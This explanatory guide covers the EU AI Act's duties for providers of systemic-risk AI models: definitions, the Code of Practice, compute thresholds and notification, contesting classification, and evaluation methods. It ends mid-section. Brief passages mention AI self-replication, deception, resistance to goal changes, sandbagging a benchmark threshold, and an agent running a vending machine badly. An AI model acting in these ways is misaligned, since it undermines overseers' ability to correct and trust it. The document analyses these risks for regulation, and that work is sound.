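# Managing systemic risks from frontier AI models under the EU AI Act: duties, methods and compliance strategy

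## What are systemic risks under the EU AI Act, and who must manage them?

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI products and how people use them, such as software that sorts job applications or helps a bank decide whether to lend. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models on which chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run. Companies that provide the most capable of these models have extra duties, because a dangerous ability in one model can turn up in every product that uses it. The Act calls such dangers systemic risks.

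### Models, systems and the companies around them

A model takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An AI system is what a person uses, typically a model plus an interface, other software and a set of instructions. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's legal definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products.

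For example, a dental practice might let patients book appointments by chatting with an assistant on its website. The assistant's replies are written by a language model that a large AI company developed and sells access to under its own name. That company is the model's provider, and it still would be if it had hired another firm to develop the model or if it gave the model away.

A smaller software firm buys access to the model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on several thousand booking conversations. Because the firm has changed another company's model, it is a downstream modifier, a term which is not in the Act's list of defined terms. The firm then links the model to a calendar, adds a chat window and sells the result to dentists. This product is an AI system, and the firm is its provider. The Act calls a company that builds a model into a system a "downstream provider", whether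 or not the company alters the model.

The dental practice is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional activity. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient who books a check-up from home is not a deployer.

Much depends on when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU for distribution or use in a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A provider can do this by selling the software firm access to the model. It can also do this by offering its own product, because a model counts as placed on the market once its provider offers a system that contains it, according to a recital of the Act reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

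Only the provider of a model has the systemic-risk duties. The dental practice does not have to assess whether the model behind its booking assistant could help someone attack a power grid, and it would have no way to find out. The software firm normally does not have to either, although under the Commission's guidelines a company that makes a large enough change to a model becomes a provider itself.

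### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act contains the definition, and a risk has to satisfy every part of it.

A systemic risk must first be a risk, which the Act defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A very unlikely event that would kill thousands can therefore be as great a risk as a milder harm that happens every week.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The Act sets a fixed threshold as well, by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) has such capabilities. The word "specific" narrows the definition considerably. If the booking assistant puts a patient down for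 the wrong day, that is not a systemic risk, because any scheduling program could make the same mistake, with or without a frontier model.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because a very large number of people and businesses depend on the models or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before treating a risk as systemic. The definition refers to the market because the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market.

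Lastly, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the software firm to the dental practice and its patients. A dangerous ability in the model meets this condition because it is available, at least in principle, to everyone with access to the model, whereas a defect in the practice's calendar affects only that practice.

Suppose the model that books dental appointments can also find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attack code, better than earlier models could. This is a systemic risk, even though the dental practice's own use is harmless, because the ability is specific to frontier models, could foreseeably affect public security, and is available to thousands of customers. The Act puts the burden on the model's developer because the practice did not create the ability and cannot remove it.

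In finance, "systemic risk" usually means that one bank's failure brings down others, but the definition in Article 3(65) does not require a chain reaction. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the detailed guidance that independent experts drafted for providers, lists cascading harm as only one of six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. The other five are that the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, materialises fast, is hard to reverse, and allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm. These six characteristics are aids to judgement, while the three that the Code calls essential come straight from the Act.

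Four risks need no such judgement from a company that follows the Code, because it must always treat them as systemic:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The four listed risks are the minimum a provider must assess. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as discrimination and the concentration of power. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks.

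### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out what the provider of a systemic-risk model must do. The wording in force since 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, comes down to this:

- Evaluation: the provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour.
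- Assessment and mitigation: it must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, and their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- Incident reporting: it must keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them and possible corrective measures to the authorities without undue delay.
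- Cybersecurity: it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure to an adequate level.

These duties add to those that apply to all general-purpose models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about their models to the companies that build on them. Some open-source models are exempt from these last two duties, unless they are systemic-risk models.

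Article 55 is short, and a provider cannot tell from the Act alone how much testing is enough, what level of risk it may accept, or when its cybersecurity counts as "adequate".

### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 3(47) treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the Office's decisions are Commission decisions. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. In the dental example, a national authority would normally supervise the booking assistant, and the AI Office would supervise the model inside it. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises both the AI Office and national authorities.

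The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared this voluntary tool with many interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

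The Code has three chapters:

- The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories keep the documentation for at least ten years, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.
- The Copyright chapter helps providers set up the copyright policy that the Act requires.
- The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide systemic-risk models.

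The Transparency and Copyright chapters are open to any provider of a general-purpose model. In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories make ten commitments:

| No. | Commitment | What the signatory undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Adopt, apply and update a standing document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risks |
| 2 | Systemic risk identification | Establish which systemic risks the model poses and develop scenarios for each |
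| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Gather information, evaluate the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the risks meet them |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Put in place safeguards that hold up against people who try to get round them |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access |
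| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Give the AI Office a document that records the risk assessment and justifies the release |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign responsibility at all levels of the company, with the resources to match |
| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| 10 | Additional documentation and transparency | Keep further records and, where necessary, publish summaries |

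Commitments 2 to 6 form a cycle. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle before it proceeds. Model evaluation, the first duty in Article 55(1), is part of commitment 3. Commitment 6 corresponds to the duty on cybersecurity, and commitment 9 to the duty on incidents.

The Framework, the Model Report, the division of responsibility and the extra records have no separate counterpart among the four duties. They concern how the company is organised and what evidence it must be able to produce. A company could in theory manage its risks well without them, but the AI Office would then have little evidence of this beyond the company's word.

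### When the duties apply

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, with fines among its powers |
| 2 August 2027 | The transition ends for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Article 113(b) of the Act sets the starting date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The duties were binding from then, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers for the first year. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and mitigate risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office still prefers these talks, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able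 to use formal powers if they fail.

Article 111(3) sets the transition period for older models. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. A model first offered in the EU in May 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one first offered in September 2025 had to comply from its first day on the market. The later date is little help to a company that releases a new leading model every few months.

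### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. News of a delay has caused some confusion about which duties the delay affects.

The delay concerns high-risk AI systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. This classification has little to do with systemic risk, so a recruitment tool built on a modest model can be high-risk, while a booking assistant built on a systemic-risk model need not be. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment,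 sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, a year later. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for systemic-risk models. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's power to fine model providers or the dates in the table above. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore says that the common description of the Omnibus as a postponement is incomplete.

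The only amendment to Chapter V is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must publish its assessment. It can no longer approve a code by implementing act.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role outside Chapter V. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. If the large AI company in the dental example sold its own booking assistant, it would answer to the AI Office for both the assistant and the model.

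## Which models are covered, and when must the Commission be told?

The duties in Article 55 apply to a company only if its model is a general-purpose AI model and belongs to the systemic-risk category. Both classifications use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The threshold is 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and 10^25 for the systemic-risk category.

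The lower figure comes not from the Act but from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind companies. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one job is outside the definition, however much compute its training took. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. A model below the figure can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks well.

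### Two routes into the systemic-risk category

A model qualifies by the first route if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model above the 10^25 compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, also allows these capabilities to be identified using benchmarks and other technical tools, so a model below the threshold could in principle qualify. The Commission can specify these tools in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It accepts in the guidelines that, without such an act, a company has to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold.

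The second route is designation. The Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, that a general-purpose model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They fall into four groups:

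- Scale: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute or a stand-in for it, such as cost, time or energy use.
- Inputs and outputs: what the model takes in and produces, including specialised material such as biological sequences.
- Capabilities: results on benchmarks, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its autonomy and the tools it can use.
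- Reach: the number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The annex does not weight its criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. A model with 10,000 business users does not enter the systemic-risk category automatically, because that number creates a presumption only about the model's reach and the Commission must still decide whether to designate it.

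The duties begin when the Commission informs the company of the designation. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model when a company fails to give the required notification. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, so failing to notify does not delay them and may lead to a fine.

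### How to estimate training compute

For a standard language model, two numbers that the developer knows in advance are enough for an estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Commission writes the formula as 6PD, with P for parameters, because it uses N for the number of chips.

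Here is the calculation for two invented models:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| B | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Data matters as much as size, so Model A would also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, is well above the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

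The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the total number would overstate their compute.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose the developer of Model B has 16,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations per second and average 40% of that speed. Training would reach 1.8 × 10^25 operations after about 33 days.

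The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the company believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and it expects the company to document its assumptions. Model A is below the 10^25 threshold even if its estimate is 30% too low. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would give less assurance, since an error of that size would put the true figure just over the threshold.

### What counts towards the total

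Pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of data, is usually only part of the total. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is that a company should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what falls on either side:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that only measure the model |
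| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the company then discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the company merges or reuses in the new one | Training a parent model from which the company distils the new one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

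Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. Developers must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discard. This can add a great deal to the total, because developers often generate many samples and keep only the best. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

These rules can put Model A above the threshold. Suppose the developer used a model with 400 billion parameters to write some of the 15 trillion training tokens. That model produced 3 trillion tokens, and the developer kept half of them. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter that a prediction needs, so generating all 3 trillion tokens adds 2 × 400 billion × 3 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^24, operations. The developer then uses another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model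 improves by trial and error. The total is now 1.02 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission, even though the model looked safely below the threshold on the simple formula.

In this example, the developer counts the compute it spent running the larger model but not the compute used to train it. The Commission treats distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, the same way. This keeps the calculation manageable, since a developer may not know how much compute went into someone else's model. But it also lets a small model acquire much of a large model's ability while its official compute stays low.

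The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it expects the provider to keep monitoring the total training compute. Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another provider's systemic-risk model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

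### When to notify the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second event usually happens first because, as a recital of the Act explains, developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute beforehand, so they can know that a model will meet the threshold long before it does.

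The Commission therefore expects a company to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the developer of Model B makes its estimate on 1 March and plans to begin training on 1 May, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, so a notification scheduled for launch week would be months late.

If the estimate is below 10^25 operations, the company does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep tracking its actual and expected use of compute. Suppose the developer of Model A decides halfway through training to add another 10 trillion tokens. Pre-training alone would then take 1.05 × 10^25 operations, and the two-week notification period starts when the developer knows this, even if the model will not reach the threshold for another month.

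The notification can be short. The company gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. It sends the documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

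Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

### How a provider can contest the classification

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and under the guidelines they must manifestly call the presumption into question.

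The provider's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced, because a model without high-impact capabilities cannot, by definition, pose systemic risks. The provider should support this with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts based on how performance grows with scale. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with mediocre forecasts than for one at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

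Safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk category, though they can count towards the provider's duty to mitigate those risks. In the Commission's view, a model that refuses every question about making pathogens, or that is available only to vetted customers, still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. A provider that concedes its model has high-impact capabilities therefore has very few grounds left for contesting the classification.

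A provider that contests the classification still has the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because the finished model performs much better than forecast. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

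A company whose model is near the threshold should therefore prepare to comply even if it expects to rebut the legal presumption. It also has to make its case early, when it may have only forecasts, which are weak evidence for a rebuttal.

### ESM3, a specialised model outside the category

The amount of compute used to train a model does not directly measure how dangerous the model is. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a model that they consider risky but that the Act does not appear to meaningfully cover.

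ESM3 is EvolutionaryScale's family of models for designing proteins. A scientist supplies partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The two larger versions are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The researchers acknowledge that they based these judgements on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The evidence that ESM3 itself is dangerous is therefore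 weak. The legal argument does not depend on that evidence, however, because the same legal gap would exist for a protein model that was undoubtedly dangerous.

The first obstacle is the definition of a general-purpose model. ESM3 produces proteins, not human language, so it fails the Commission's usual test. The guidelines also exclude models that only simulate physical systems, and a protein model arguably does only that.

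Compute is only the second obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. That figure is hard to reconcile with the smallest version. Using the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, 6ND gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for that version, which is the one anyone can download. On that estimate, it would fall below even the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

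If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23, a protein model such as ESM3 would still not be covered, because both the threshold and the Commission's power to designate models apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3 is therefore better evidence against the Commission's reading of "general-purpose" than against the compute threshold.

The Act leaves some room to argue that a specialised biological model is general-purpose. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind, although the phrase would also fit a general model that handles both text and DNA. However, Article 3(63) requires "a wide range of distinct tasks", and it is doubtful whether several tasks within protein science are distinct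 enough.

The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could interpret the definition broadly and designate ESM3, which the researchers consider the easiest short-term step. It could also revise its guidelines to recognise generality within a specialised field. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate models that are not general-purpose. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The first two remedies are quick, but a company could challenge a designation in court, and the guidelines would not bind the judges. An amendment would take longer but would give designations a firmer legal basis, because the Commission would not have to classify a model that only designs proteins as "general".

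### Whether to keep the compute threshold

The best argument for a simple compute threshold is that a company can calculate 6ND before it trains anything, whereas it can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. With a benchmark threshold, the Commission would learn about a dangerous model at the end of training at the earliest. Compute is also hard to dispute, because two engineers with the same training plan will arrive at similar numbers. They may disagree about which benchmarks matter, and a developer could stay below a benchmark threshold by making its model do badly on the test.

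The threshold determines which providers must notify the Commission, and they can then contest the classification, so it does less than critics sometimes assume. If it is too low, some companies must notify the Commission and carry out unnecessary assessments, but if it is too high, the Commission may learn of a dangerous model only after release. The second mistake is harder to undo, which is a reason to err towards a low threshold and make it easier for ordinary models to leave the category.

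A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways as technology advances. Each year more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, so the category includes more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from less compute, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a much larger one. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

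The underlying difficulty is that the Act's definition compares each model with the most advanced current models. When a better model comes out, an older one that can help someone build a biological weapon may drop out of the "most advanced" group. Its provider then has a good argument for removing it from the systemic-risk category, even though the new release did not make it any safer.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, though Parliament and the Council can object. It has said that it might adjust the number or add further thresholds so that the category still covers only the most advanced models. Its Joint Research Centre has published outside studies on the alternatives, including *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

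France and Germany have pushed for a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would leave more models to designation, which depends on those criteria.

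Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to exceed it. The threshold in the Act is still 10^25. A company planning a training run should use that figure, since a review does not excuse a missed notification.

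## How are systemic risks identified and measured?

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider must work out what harm it could cause. Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, divide this work into identification and analysis. A signatory first lists the systemic risks that its model poses and describes how each could lead to harm. It then gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. A provider that has not signed has the same duties under Article 55 but can meet them in another way.

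### The four risks every signatory must assess

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a signatory assesses whether its model makes an attack or accident easier to cause or more harmful. The Code covers every stage, from designing a weapon and acquiring the materials to releasing it. It singles out models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could have. A model that only repeats a school chemistry textbook does neither, but one that can tell an amateur why his laboratory work keeps failing might lower the barriers, even if every fact it gives him is already in print.

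Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Here too, the signatory considers whether the model lowers barriers to attacks or increases their impact, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them or running many attacks at once.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This can happen without any malicious user. The Code's list of possible causes includes self-replication, deception, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and behaviour that doesn't match what people intended.

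Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target must be a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that talks one customer into an expensive phone contract does not meet the definition. The Code draws attention to long conversations and to people who cannot tell that they are being influenced.

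A signatory has to assess all four areas, but it can conclude from the analysis that its model poses little risk in one or more of them.

### How a signatory finds other risks

To identify other risks, signatories to the Code start from the types of harm in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, environmental damage, economic insecurity and interference with democratic processes. A signatory must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has published or given it.

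The signatory then examines where each risk on this first list would come from. The Code groups the possible sources:

- Capabilities are what the model can do, such as planning over long periods or writing attack code.
- Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or treating some groups of people worse than others.
- Affordances and context are what surrounds it, such as its access to tools, the number of users and how closely people supervise it.

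These sources of risk add to one another. A model that can write attack code is more worrying if it also tends to ignore instructions, and more worrying still if it has internet access and nobody checks what it does.

Finally, the signatory keeps the risks that have the three essential characteristics taken from the Act's definition. Suppose the developer of Model B, the 200-billion-parameter model in the compute examples, finds that the model ranks job applicants lower when they have foreign-sounding names. Thousands of employers could use the model, so the effect on the market may be significant and can spread at scale. But much smaller models have the same bias, so the developer can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the developer can exclude the risk regardless of how many applicants it affects.

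### Do fundamental rights get too little weight?

Discrimination against job applicants illustrates a wider dispute about how the regime treats fundamental rights. None of the four risks that every signatory must assess is about fundamental rights as such, although according to the Code, manipulation could undermine them. A signatory assesses discrimination or mass surveillance as a systemic risk only if its own search identifies it.

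In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the Act defines systemic risk too narrowly. They see no clear reason why discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since other models can cause the same disruption. They propose four criteria instead: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and complex connections through which failures spread. A biased model that many employers and lenders use could satisfy these criteria even if it were not among the most advanced.

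Hacker and colleagues also object to assessing models one at a time. Research on financial crises concentrates on how institutions interact, and they want work on AI risk to look at how models interact in the same way. For example, several models trained on similar data might all reject the same applicants, though no single provider would see the pattern in its own tests. The Code partly addresses this objection by including interactions and collusion between models among its sources of risk, but each signatory still assesses its own model.

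The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter defend the narrower scope. In a statement published with the Code, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they want the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their statement covers the regime's general scope and does not discuss discrimination.

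The chairs have the better argument on the wording of the Act, because Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. They also have a practical argument, which is that duties binding a handful of companies will do little to prevent discrimination if it comes from models of every size.

Other EU laws are meant to deal with many of these harms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act after sexualised fake images from its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the AI Act's own main rules for recruitment software will not apply until December 2027, and critics can fairly call this a gap.

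The Commission has not publicly adopted the chairs' reading. When enforcement began in August 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, so a signatory would be unwise to dismiss the whole category. An advanced model's ability to identify an anonymous critic from scattered online traces, for example, fits the definition much better than ordinary bias does. The signatory must describe its search in the Model Report, so it should record why it kept or rejected each candidate risk.

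### From a risk to a scenario

A risk such as "cyber offence" is too broad to test, so for each risk on its list, a signatory has to develop scenarios that describe how the harm might come about. The Code lets the signatory decide the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided both are appropriate.

A useful scenario states who acts, what skills and money they have, what they do with the model, and who is harmed. An example is "Five criminals with ordinary technical skills and €20,000 for computing use the model to break into hospital networks and shut them down for ransom." "Criminals use the model for hacking" gives a tester too little detail.

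The detail in the scenario determines how much help the testers must give the model, because they have to match the abilities of the people involved. It also shows which steps in the attack need testing. If the criminals can already buy stolen passwords, testing whether the model can obtain them adds little, but testing whether it can take over the network once inside is important.

A company can only write scenarios for risks it has thought of, so the Code also requires open-ended testing. Testers explore the model without a fixed script and look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

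### Evidence from outside the model and from tests

Risk analysis involves gathering general information, evaluating the model, modelling the risk and estimating it, with further evidence from monitoring after release. The order of these steps is flexible. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company should use its work on how a harm might unfold to help decide which tests to run, then use the test results in its estimate.

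Some of the evidence does not depend on the particular model. A signatory might read the scientific literature, study past attacks, interview experts or forecast how far the price of computing will fall. To tell what difference the model makes in the hospital scenario, it would need to know how often criminals attack hospitals now, how often they succeed and how long hospitals take to recover.

Evidence about the model itself comes mainly from evaluations. The Code mentions several methods and leaves the choice to the signatory, as long as the method suits the model and the risk:

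| Method | What testers do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and benchmarks | Give the model many questions or tasks with known answers | Knowing the answer is different from being able to act on it |
| Task-based evaluations | Have the model carry out a job, such as breaking into a test computer | The test setting is usually simpler than the real one |
| Red-teaming | Try to provoke dangerous behaviour or get round the safeguards | A failed attempt does not prove that nobody could succeed |
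| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the model with people who do not | They are slow and costly, and the groups are often small |
| Model organisms | Deliberately train a model to have a bad trait and study it | The trait may work differently when it arises by accident |
| Simulations | Run the model in an artificial version of a real situation | The results depend on how realistic the simulation is |

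The Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. The evaluations must also be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

Internal validity means that a result is correct for the setting in which the test took place. If half the questions were in the model's training data, a high score may show only that the model remembers them. Testers can improve internal validity by keeping test questions out of training, repeating runs, using large enough samples and examining what the model did as well as its score.

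A test result has external validity if it is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which results from one setting gave much too favourable a view of how a system would perform in another. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its own offices, and the business lost money. Results there improved substantially when the company repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools. But when the same system was then used at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

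Reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can support this by giving the AI Office its test materials or by having independent researchers repeat the work.

These requirements were well ahead of normal practice when the Code appeared. CSET cited a finding that fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The tests that companies ran also appeared to lack validity.

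### Drawing out a model's full ability

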